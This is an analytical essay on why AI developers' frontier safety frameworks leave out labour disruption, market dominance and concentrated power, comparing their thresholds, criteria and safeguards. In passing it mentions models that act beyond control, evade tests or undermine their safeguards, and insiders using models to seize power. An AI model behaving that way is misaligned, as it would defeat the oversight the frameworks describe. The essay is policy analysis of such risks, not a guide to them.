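# Why frontier safety frameworks leave out job losses and concentrated power

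## What frontier safety frameworks assess and what they leave out

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for identifying, testing for and reducing the worst risks of its most capable models. Examples include the Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Preparedness Framework from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Most of the risks in these documents involve either people using a model to do something terrible, such as making a biological weapon, or a model acting or improving itself beyond human control.

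AI could also do large-scale damage by putting very many people out of work, leaving a handful of companies in control of an industry, or giving a small group political power that nobody else can check. The frameworks contain no test for job losses or corporate control of an industry, and they address unchecked political power only in places. Critics consider this a serious gap. Defenders answer that a framework is the wrong tool for such problems, or that governments should deal with them.

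METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined them later. Twelve had published theirs by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

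### From a threat to a decision

Biological weapons are among the threats that the twelve policies most often cover, and they illustrate how a framework works. The process starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to disaster. In the relevant threat model from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), someone with basic technical training makes a known biological or chemical weapon with the model's help, and attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups become more likely and frequent.

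OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds for biology, which are stated levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives such a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the novice could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT and its competitors came out after 2021, so the comparison is with search engines and textbooks. A model reaches the much higher "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if, connected to laboratory tools, it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat with no human involved.

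OpenAI cannot test this directly, so it relies on evaluations that approximate it. Specialists write questions and tasks that cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, including fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. Other tests check whether the model can use tools, for instance to order ingredients online. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. It decides in advance what score suggests that a model may have reached the threshold, and it treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the scores are inconclusive, it can turn to slower evidence, such as laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators.

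If the model has crossed the threshold, the company needs safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or restrict access to trusted users. It also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the other protections. Most of the documents leave it to judgement how effective safeguards must be, but Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives illustrative figures. On one set of requests related to biological weapons, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when the requests include typical attempts to trick it. Meta adds that it may require higher rates for more capable models.

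The last step is deciding whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or ask for better protection. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI is not to release a model at the High threshold until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company is to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

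OpenAI's framework has an escape clause based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools or other developers' models already create. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

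These thresholds do get used. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then preparing. "Could not rule out" is a fairly cautious standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, explains that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had.

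Other developers vary the procedure. When a model reaches one of the main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the framework requires a "safety case", an assessable written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026, Meta softened its rules by changing its prescribed response to a critical-risk model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

The largest change is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic used to promise to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it commits unconditionally only to the first. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its models' risks and explains whether the benefits justify them.

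All these versions of the procedure must start from a named risk. A developer needs a threat model to set a threshold, and needs a threshold before an evaluation result can delay a release. The developer may still hold a model back because of a harm that is missing from the list, but nothing in the framework would prompt that decision. People therefore argue about scope, the set of risks that a framework commits the developer to assess and act on.

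### The risks on each list

The table shows what six documents from five developers cover, as of mid-2026. The sixth is the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "misalignment" means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

| Document | Risks it covers | How grave the harm must be |
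|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars |
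| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | "Severe harm", with no figure |
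| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological; loss of control | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm, with no figure |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework (June 2026) | CBRN; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation | "Significant or severe" outcomes, with no figure |

Some developers also list risks that they do not yet fully assess. OpenAI tests the capability areas in its Tracked Categories before each covered deployment and ties them to required safeguards. It also has Research Categories, such as nuclear and radiological weapons, which it studies but does not yet measure in the same way. Meta has a similar set of "emerging" outcomes that includes AI control of drones and other machinery. Neither OpenAI's Research Categories nor Meta's emerging outcomes include employment or market structure.

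The lists overlap heavily but are not identical. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, which all the other documents cover. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI then brought manipulation back in the document it wrote for regulators, though it describes its approach there as exploratory. xAI follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in choosing its four areas. The technology alone therefore does not determine what a framework covers, since companies with similar products have made different choices and legal requirements have changed them.

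None of the twelve policies in METR's comparison lists employment, market structure or the concentration of power among the threats it covers. The comparison does show that a framework can cover social harms as well as weapons and AI that escapes human control. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and the chip maker NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale. METR notes that both companies focus more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophe, so their policies are weak evidence about what Anthropic or OpenAI could sensibly do.

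### How severe is severe

The definitions of severe harm give only limited support to the idea that frameworks leave out job losses and concentrated markets because they are not bad enough.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its bar at hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. For illustration, if ten million workers each lost $40,000 a year in pay, the total would be $400 billion in the first year. OpenAI's definition leaves it unclear whether lost pay counts as "economic damage" when an employer or a customer gains from the same change. Still, mass unemployment could plausibly reach a figure of that size. If the framework excludes it, the reason must mainly be the other tests OpenAI applies when it picks risks, such as whether the harm is sudden or impossible to remedy.

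The OpenAI document for regulators sets a much lower threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, with the financial figure at least a hundred times lower. But the losses must arise "from a single incident", and job losses do not usually happen that way. If ten thousand employers each dismissed a hundred people over three years, a million jobs would be lost without any single incident. These thresholds are only examples within a broader definition of severe harm, so the wording does not strictly rule out a wider reading, but it strongly suggests a focus on accidents and attacks.

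Anthropic gives no general figure for catastrophic risk. It says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. Read plainly, the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" could include an unemployment crisis or a seizure of power as easily as a pandemic, but the phrase gives no way to tell when a harm is large enough to count. Severity alone also doesn't qualify a harm for inclusion, because Anthropic wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

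In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier of thresholds to its framework but no new subjects. The tier is for harm that is significant but not severe, and it applies to CBRN weapons and misalignment, which the framework already covered.

### The three missing effects

None of the six documents sets a threshold for labour disruption, meaning workers' loss of jobs, pay or bargaining power because AI does their work. Several do include thresholds for whether AI can replace workers, but only in AI research. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Google DeepMind has a threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. An employer thinking of replacing staff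 would make much the same comparison, but the developers make it because AI that does AI research could speed up progress until nobody can keep track of the dangers. The threat model does not include what happens to the researchers, and the thresholds do not cover other occupations, such as accounting or translation.

Economic effects do come up elsewhere, as benefits. Meta's framework includes an assessment of benefits, and Meta gives revenue and productivity as examples that might be quantifiable, though it notes that any such figure involves subjective judgement. A productivity gain can count in favour of a model, but the framework has no corresponding place for any job losses that the gain may cause.

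The frameworks also leave out market concentration, in which a few firms control a large share of an industry's sales, computing power or customers. They often mention competitors, but mostly as part of the background risk, because a model adds less harm if another company's model is equally dangerous and less well protected. Anthropic also makes a commitment that applies if it is clearly ahead of everyone in building a highly capable model. It would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. This commitment treats the lead as a reason for extra care about the listed risks, but not as a hazard in itself.

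The frameworks only partly leave out power concentration, which means a small group gaining economic, political or military power that others cannot check, whether lawfully or not. Anthropic comes closest to addressing it. Its threshold for automated research covers fields in which fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Its recommendations for the industry at that threshold include controls on a company's own staff, up to the chief executive. However, Anthropic currently tests models only on AI research for this threshold, partly because that field is easier to assess. A model that shifted the balance of power through robotics would not meet the current test unless it also met the standard for AI research.

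Google DeepMind lists "structural risks" as one of the ways AI that speeds up AI research could lead to severe harm. The term usually means risks that arise from how many actors, incentives and institutions respond to AI, rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. Labour disruption and concentrated power would both fit that description, but Google DeepMind uses the term only in connection with AI research and doesn't define it in its glossary. Developers that cover manipulation also touch on political power. OpenAI, for example, counts election interference and the undermining of democratic processes as manipulation. The threat in that category is someone misusing a model to distort public opinion, not the lawful growth of the company that owns the model.

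### Silence and stated exclusion

Frontier safety frameworks mostly don't mention harms to jobs and markets, though they include some general sentences pointing to other policies. Anthropic writes that its "Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". A usage policy sets rules for what customers may do with a model. OpenAI writes in a footnote that its "safety stack addresses a broad spectrum of risks", including many below the level of severe harm. Google DeepMind says that Google's wider practices "address other risks in addition to the severe risks in scope".

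None of these sentences mentions employment, competition or political power. They show that the companies have other policies, but not whether those policies deal with the three effects or what they would do about them. In these sentences, Anthropic and Google DeepMind neither declare job losses to be outside their safety work nor promise to address them elsewhere. xAI is even less specific, saying that it "may identify and assess other risks" and that severe harms may affect society as a whole. This wording doesn't commit xAI to assessing any particular risk or exclude any.

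OpenAI gave a paragraph of reasons when it stopped tracking persuasion. It gave another when it moved nuclear weapons to its research list, explaining that the key information is classified and the materials are hard to get. Outsiders can dispute these reasons because they are published. The framework contains no such explanation for jobs, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the company considered labour disruption and rejected it or never considered it.

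Meta comes closest to stating an exclusion. It lists the criteria a risk must meet and acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will not meet them, for example because "they may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It writes that these harms "remain serious and are addressed through other safety and integrity processes". Meta excludes these harms by type and does not name labour disruption, but a slow loss of jobs that retraining or benefits could partly repair would seem to fall within the exclusion. Meta does not apply the principle entirely consistently, since its emerging outcomes include a gradual loss of human oversight as society comes to rely on AI.

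## The case that these effects do not fit the method

Meta's exclusion of gradual or partly repairable harms is part of a broader defence of the frameworks' scope. Someone can believe that AI will disastrously put millions of people out of work and still think a frontier safety framework is the wrong tool for the problem. For a framework to work, the developer needs a test it can run before release that predicts the harm reasonably well, and a safeguard that reduces the harm and still leaves a product to sell. According to this defence, biological weapons meet both conditions and job losses meet neither, so adding job losses would make the policy longer without changing any decision.

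### The developers' criteria

OpenAI states its criteria most fully. It makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk passes all five of these tests:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm in the capability area, enabled by frontier AI.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area would lead to severe harm, as OpenAI defines it.
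- Net new: nobody could currently bring about the outcome as described (at that scale, by that actor or for that cost) with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

These tests come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, and they may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when Astra became its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

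OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it drew partly on Meta's work. Two months earlier, Meta's first Frontier AI Framework (2025) had listed four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's wording of the last one is almost identical. Meta has no separate test for measurability, but its plausibility criterion has a similar effect because it requires a threat scenario that the company can simulate. Meta chose these criteria because it wanted a framework it could implement and release decisions based on evidence. An enormous harm can therefore fail the criteria only because the procedure doesn't suit it.

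The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has a looser version. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes four features of the risks for which frameworks are "especially valuable":

- Heightened marginal risk: the model makes things more dangerous than existing tools do. If a search engine would serve an attacker about as well, restricting the model achieves little.
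- Severity and scale: the harm could be catastrophic, which for the Forum includes economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Sorting risks this way lets a company spend its effort in proportion.
- Credibility: there is a credible pathway to extreme harm, even if an unlikely one. Developers have little historical evidence to go on, so they need some protection against pure speculation.
- Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could be instantaneous or impossible to reverse once something triggers it. Such risks tend to give too little warning for a developer to react in time.

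A measure as drastic as holding back a model is easiest to justify when the harm would be fast and irreversible. If a harm builds up over years, people can notice it and respond, so there is less need to stop the release.

The Frontier Model Forum also argues that countries broadly agree about these dangers, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. It says this agreement makes the dangers well suited to safety engineering methods, such as fixed thresholds and tests of whether a safeguard works. For example, people can set a threshold for a nerve gas attack without first settling whether the attack would be bad, but they disagree about how bad it is when a machine takes over a tedious job.

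### Four cases

The table applies OpenAI's five tests to four outcomes. In the first, someone with basic technical training makes a known pathogen with a model's help. In the others, 2 million office workers lose their jobs to AI over a few years, one AI developer comes to dominate its industry, and a few people inside a developer use its best models to take over a government. OpenAI's framework works through only the pathogen case, so the verdicts on the other three are interpretations of its wording.

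| Test | Known pathogen | Mass job loss | Market dominance | Seizure of power by insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Measurable | Passes, with a lot of uncertainty | Doubtful | Fails | Partly passes |
| Severe | Passes | Depends on whether lost pay counts | Doubtful | Passes if violent, otherwise unclear |
| Net new | Passes | Depends on the description | Mostly fails | Passes |
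| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Passes |

The requirement that a harm be plausible excludes very little. Job losses meet it, because a model could do the work for less than the wage, employers could adopt it, and the people they dismiss could fail to find comparable jobs. Meta's version is harder to satisfy because it requires scenarios that can be simulated. A developer can simulate a novice's attempt to follow a laboratory procedure, but a simulated labour market would rest heavily on guesses about how employers and governments behave.

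Measurability is a bigger obstacle, although even the pathogen risk can be measured only with some difficulty. When it rewrote its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Still, the tests are relevant to the danger, because it is hard to see how giving a would-be attacker more competent help could make an attack less likely.

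A developer can test whether a model does an accountant's work, but could infer little from a high score about whether accountants would lose their jobs. That also depends on employers' costs, customers' demand and the law. If accounting became much cheaper and businesses bought far more of it, a better model could even increase the number of accountants.

A low score might be more informative than a high one, and critics could use this to object. OpenAI's wording refers to the *potential* for severe harm, so it doesn't require a forecast. A test could show that a model fails most accounting tasks and therefore can't replace many accountants. Biology tests provide much the same reassurance, but only while models fail them.

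Market dominance fails this test because it depends on what rivals have. A company with no rivals dominates, but it would have to compete if nine others had equally good models, and its model would get the same score in both situations. Market share is easy to measure, but only after the product is on sale.

The insider case partly fits the method. Developers already evaluate some of the capabilities that a group of insiders would need, including cyberattacks and automated research. But the danger also depends on which employees have access to the models and whether anyone would notice what they were doing. A company can check those things with an audit, but not by testing the model.

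On severity, if the 2 million workers each lost $50,000 a year in pay, the total would be $100 billion a year. That exceeds the Forum's threshold of tens of billions but falls short of OpenAI's hundreds of billions. If they stayed out of work for three years, the $300 billion total would also meet OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI does not say over what period to add up the damage, so it is unclear whether these losses would qualify.

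Whether lost pay counts as damage is also an open question. Suppose AI does the old work and the 2 million people eventually find new jobs paying $30,000 a year. If their pay roughly reflects what they produce, the economy gains $60 billion of output a year, minus the cost of running the AI, but the workers are $40 billion a year worse off. Someone adding up national output would record a gain and treat the lost wages as money that moved to employers, customers and AI companies.

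This would be a strong point for the defence if developers always counted that way, but Meta does not. Its current framework lists "significant financial loss" through large-scale fraud, extortion and scams as a catastrophic outcome. Stolen money also moves from one person to another, and Meta does not subtract the scammer's gain. A sensible distinction is that fraud is a crime and dismissing staff is usually legal, but this concerns which losses people have a right to avoid, and neither OpenAI nor Meta includes it in its test of severity.

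Market dominance raises the same problem. A supplier that overcharged by 10% on $1 trillion of annual sales would take $100 billion a year from its customers and keep it. A seizure of power raises a different problem, because OpenAI's definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, not the loss of self-government. A violent coup could easily kill thousands of people and meet that definition, but a bloodless one that left the economy running would not.

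Whether an outcome is net new depends heavily on how someone describes it. Governments could make known pathogens long before AI, so the pathogen case qualifies only because of the words "by that threat actor". The same words help the insider case, because although coups are old, plotters have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. A handful of employees who used AI to replace those people would be a new kind of actor.

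Job losses could be classed as either an old harm or a new one. Recessions and earlier machines have put millions out of work, but no employer in 2021 could have replaced staff across dozens of office occupations for a fraction of their pay. Market dominance is hard to present as new, because companies have dominated industries for centuries, unless one firm came to supply most of the intellectual work in the economy.

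A harm meets the last test if it is either sudden or beyond any feasible remedy. On a plain reading, job losses are neither, because they would mount up over months or years, and governments know how to pay benefits, retrain people and redistribute income. Meta gives gradual harms as an example of what may fall outside its criteria, but under the test's wording a gradual harm fails only if it can also be remedied.

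A risk does not have to develop quickly to be on the existing list. An epidemic spreads over weeks and doctors can treat some of the sick, but it qualifies because its deaths are irreversible. OpenAI justified tracking AI self-improvement partly because the risk is "potentially irremediable". One sign of its Critical threshold for self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustainable for several months.

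For job losses, much depends on what "feasible" means. Income support is feasible in the sense that governments already provide it. Whether they would provide enough for millions of people who had lost their bargaining power is a political question, which no developer can answer by testing a model. Competition law is a comparable remedy for market dominance. A seized government is harder to remedy, because the people who seized it control the courts and police that would have to remove them.

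These effects fail the method's criteria for different reasons, so answering one objection would not answer the others. Better labour statistics might make job losses measurable, but the losses would still be gradual and at least partly repairable. Better statistics would not help with market dominance, which fails almost every criterion. The seizure of power fails least clearly. The main obstacles to including it are that the definition of severity overlooks bloodless coups and that the danger depends partly on the company's own controls.

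Developers have already brought part of the insider case into their frameworks. OpenAI writes that its approach to Critical capabilities must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic notes that internal tools are less restricted than products and that an insider might modify a model without permission. The defence is therefore much stronger for job losses and markets than for misuse by a developer's own staff.

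### Blocking some uses or blocking the product

Even if someone invented a good test for job losses, the developer would still need a way to respond when a model crossed the threshold.

A developer can address weapons risks by blocking a small set of uses while still selling the model for others. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns, to stop material that could help with biological or chemical weapons. Vetted researchers can get exemptions. Most customers never ask how to culture a pathogen, so they lose very little.

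Refusals, monitoring and limits on access all depend on distinguishing dangerous requests or people from harmless ones, but job losses come from the ordinary work that customers pay for. A request to reconcile a month's invoices could come from an accountant who wants to save time or from a firm that has just dismissed its accountant. The wording would be the same, and the firm would be doing nothing wrong. Monitors would have nothing to look for, and a rule that gave access only to trusted customers would have to count employers as untrusted.

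The developer could still raise its prices, limit how much each customer uses, make the model worse at accounting, or delay the release. Each of these measures would protect jobs by withholding what customers wanted, and many customers could switch to a competitor whose model was nearly as good. OpenAI made a similar argument when it stopped tracking persuasion. It found that persuasion did not meet its criteria, and it also wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned the problem to other measures, such as limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying.

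Researchers outside the AI companies have drawn a similar line. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a proposed catalogue of AI risks for public services in India, counts something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Biased lending decisions qualify because better training data might help. *ASTRA* excludes labour market disruption, which it puts in a separate class of systemic risks that technical changes alone cannot solve, though it says this class includes some of the most existential threats from AI.

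The rule Aggarwal and colleagues propose is arguable, since an AI that was bad at accounting might conceivably protect accountants. But they also define safety risks as design flaws that make a system depart from its intended function, and a model that does an accountant's job well is working as intended.

These effects do differ from the risks already in the frameworks, but the difference is not absolute. In cybersecurity, a request to find flaws in a program may come from a criminal or from the engineer responsible for fixing it. Meta acknowledges that it is difficult to separate the two cleanly, and it plans to give qualified customers access that it denies to others. Such selective access is still possible in cybersecurity because there are trusted defenders who can receive it.

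AI self-improvement is a harder case for the defence. The danger comes from a developer using its own model for ordinary research, which is what the developer built it to do, so refusing some users' requests would not address it. At the High threshold, OpenAI requires only security controls for this category, and at the Critical threshold it must halt development, as with biological weapons. OpenAI therefore already tracks a risk whose main remedy is to halt development, and it evidently thinks the possible loss of human control justifies so blunt a measure. A defender has to argue that job losses do not justify it, which is a claim about how bad they are compared with losing control of AI rather than about method.

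A developer can deal with insiders more easily than with markets. It can split up access to its systems, keep logs and require several people to approve a sensitive action, all without changing its customers' product. Anthropic, for example, plans to keep comprehensive records of its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by both employees and models.

### The argument from focus

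Even if a jobs threshold were somewhat useful, adding one might weaken a developer's work on other risks. Anthropic wants to keep its policy "focused on our most central measures" for the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, rather than expand it to cover every obligation. That sentence is mainly about legal requirements, but the same reasoning applies to jobs. Meta was blunter in its first framework, saying it wanted to concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons instead of "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks".

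The argument is that a framework works by focusing a company's staff on a few commitments. Blocking dangerous biology requests, for example, takes researchers to build the classifiers, engineers to run them cheaply in a live product, and sales staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked. All of these people have other work, and a written commitment that the company's leaders visibly support makes it harder for any of them to put the task off. If the policy contained fifteen such commitments, each would be easier to ignore.

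Some evidence supports this. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and it has had the stronger protections in place since May 2025. Safeguards also cost money that the company could spend elsewhere. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

A commitment that a company cannot keep may be worse than a distraction. Anthropic found that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards its old policy implied. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged its own highest security standard for model weights to be "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the later requirements so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would go against the policy's purpose and rewrote the policy instead.

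A promise to prevent mass unemployment would be even harder to keep. When a very capable model came near the threshold, the company would have to either withdraw its best product on uncertain evidence while its rivals sold theirs, or find a reason to conclude that the model was still below the threshold. Everyone involved would be tempted to choose the second option. Staff who got used to reasoning that way about jobs might start to do the same about pathogens. And if the company openly dropped the promise, outsiders would have less reason to believe the promises it could keep.

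This is a good argument against a threshold that can stop a release. It is weaker against a duty to study and report on job losses, because that work would occupy economists rather than biologists and would not put any launch at risk. The evidence is also limited, because Anthropic is assessing its own policy, and its experience shows only that a narrow goal helped, not that a wider policy would have done worse. Developers do add subjects when they think it worthwhile. Google DeepMind added manipulation in 2025 and Meta added loss of control in 2026, so neither can believe that every addition ruins the focus.

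### Risks that nobody has learned to measure

Critics can also object that these criteria favour risks developers have already studied. Biological risk looks measurable partly because companies have spent years trying to measure it and have paid for laboratory trials. Once a risk is on the list, developers build evaluations for it, which then justify its place there. Job losses are not on the list, so they don't get the evaluations that would help them qualify. If the largest danger is hard to test for, a policy built around testing will leave it out.

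Meta's treatment of loss of control suggests that a company can adapt the method when it wants to. Meta tracks the failure of particular controls, such as the ability to monitor a model in operation, and assumes that such failures would eventually lead to catastrophic harm. It does this because it could not list the catastrophes that might follow if people lost control of an AI system, many of which "may not be reasonably foreseeable". Anthropic has loosened its method too. It relies more on written arguments and no longer tries to specify in advance exactly which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that wanted to cover job losses could presumably adapt its method similarly.

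Defenders of the criteria can reasonably reply that a company that could delay or approve a release because of a harm it had no way to assess would be acting on intuition, and outsiders could not check its decision. The criteria also don't require developers to ignore what they can't yet measure. OpenAI has Research Categories for such risks, and for each one it undertakes to develop threat models, work on better evaluations and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. If AI becomes able to survive and copy itself without human help, OpenAI plans to move that capability into the Tracked Categories. The Frontier Model Forum also describes developers studying how people use their released models, and consulting experts from fields outside the current scope, to find risks they have missed.

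However, the reply makes the absence of job losses harder to explain. A capability can be a Research Category without passing the five tests if it could cause or contribute to severe harm and OpenAI thinks work on it is necessary now. Of the five capabilities on OpenAI's research list, one concerns nuclear and radiological weapons, and the other four concern models that act on their own, evade tests or undermine their safeguards. Being hard to measure did not keep any of them off the list, and the criteria would not rule out job losses for being gradual. OpenAI would need a different reason to leave them out, such as that job losses could never be severe enough, or that somebody else is better placed to deal with them.

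## The case that these effects belong to governments and other bodies

A developer could accept that AI will put millions of people out of work, and even that the losses are predictable, and still believe that governments should deal with them. It might think that a company has no right to settle such questions for everyone else, that it lacks the tools to help, or that holding back alone would achieve little. These arguments are much more convincing for job losses than for a developer's own power.

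### Who has the right to decide

If a developer promised not to release any model that would eliminate more than a million jobs, its managers would have to decide that a million losses were acceptable and two million were not. They would also have to weigh accountants' wages against cheaper accounting for small businesses, and jobs in one country against lower prices in another. Legislatures make choices like these when they write tax and employment law. Voters elect legislators and can remove them if they dislike the results, but they don't elect the managers of an AI company.

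This problem is much smaller when a developer blocks help with biological weapons. Most governments have signed treaties banning such weapons, so the developer is following a policy that states have already agreed on. The Frontier Model Forum's contrast between dangers that countries agree on and harms that cultures see differently also supports the argument about legitimacy.

People disagree, for example, about the value of work. Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework in June that recommends public spending on jobs such as teaching and care, partly to keep paid work available for people who want it. Anthropic acknowledges that this reason depends on a value judgement not everyone shares, namely that work gives people something income alone does not. It also expects the right policies to vary with each country's labour law and social contract.

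International agreement explains only part of the existing list, however. No treaty forbids companies from automating their own research, and governments disagree about the global balance of power, which Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly meant to protect. Even when everyone agrees that an outcome is terrible, someone has to decide how much risk of it is worth taking, and unelected executives already make that judgement about pandemics on other people's behalf. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the scaling policy make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate and what it means for releases. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable "requires inclusive public discourse".

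Defenders can answer that somebody has to make those judgements quickly, because an attack could happen before any legislature acts, whereas job losses leave time for elections and new laws. They can also say that society normally lets companies sell lawful products and sets the limits itself. For example, nobody expected the makers of spreadsheet software to decide how many bookkeepers the economy should have. I think both points are fair, but the first depends on job losses happening slowly.

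### Google DeepMind's structural risks

Google DeepMind gives the clearest account of risks that a developer cannot solve alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's research plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Here, AGI means AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

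"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" sorts risks by cause. In misuse, a user deliberately causes harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and in a mistake it does so unknowingly. Structural risks are "harms arising from multi-agent dynamics involving multiple people, organizations, or AI systems", which nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The paper adds that no human or AI intends these harms, and that their cause acts over a long enough period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it".

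The paper does not list unemployment as an example, although unemployment fits the definition. It mentions work as a source of achievement that people might lose, and inequality as a strain on democracy. Its other examples are AI gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities, and surveillance that keeps dictatorships in place. Shah and colleagues leave open whether any of these would count as severe harm.

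The paper leaves structural risks out of scope because each one often needs its own approach and solutions "often require new norms or institutions", which a developer cannot easily create. It also expresses doubt that one technical solution would work for most of these problems, and suggests that people may need a wider political discussion to decide what counts as a solution. It leaves the problems for future work and doesn't assign them to any particular government.

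If developers get better at training models to follow loosely worded aims, regulators could set rules that are hard to write down exactly. For instance, a government might require workplace AI to help junior staff learn instead of doing all their work for them.

These are good reasons to leave structural risks out of a technical research plan, but weaker reasons to leave them out of a company's whole safety policy, because a company can also publish information, change its prices or lobby for a law.

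The assumption that there is plenty of time is also doubtful. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and that it could then speed up research so much that people have "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". Labour markets might then also change too fast for governments to respond.

A seizure of power by a developer's own leaders fits none of the four categories. It is neither a mistake nor a structural risk, because the leaders intend it. It is also not misuse or misalignment, because both must go against the developer's wishes. The categories are not meant to be exhaustive, but the paper's reasons for setting structural risks aside do not cover this case.

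### Tools that only states have

People who lose their jobs need an income and a way into other work. Paying 2 million displaced workers $20,000 each would cost $40 billion a year. Anthropic's $200 million fund for economic research would cover a single payment of $100 to each of them. Governments can raise the $40 billion through taxes, and they already run benefit and training systems.

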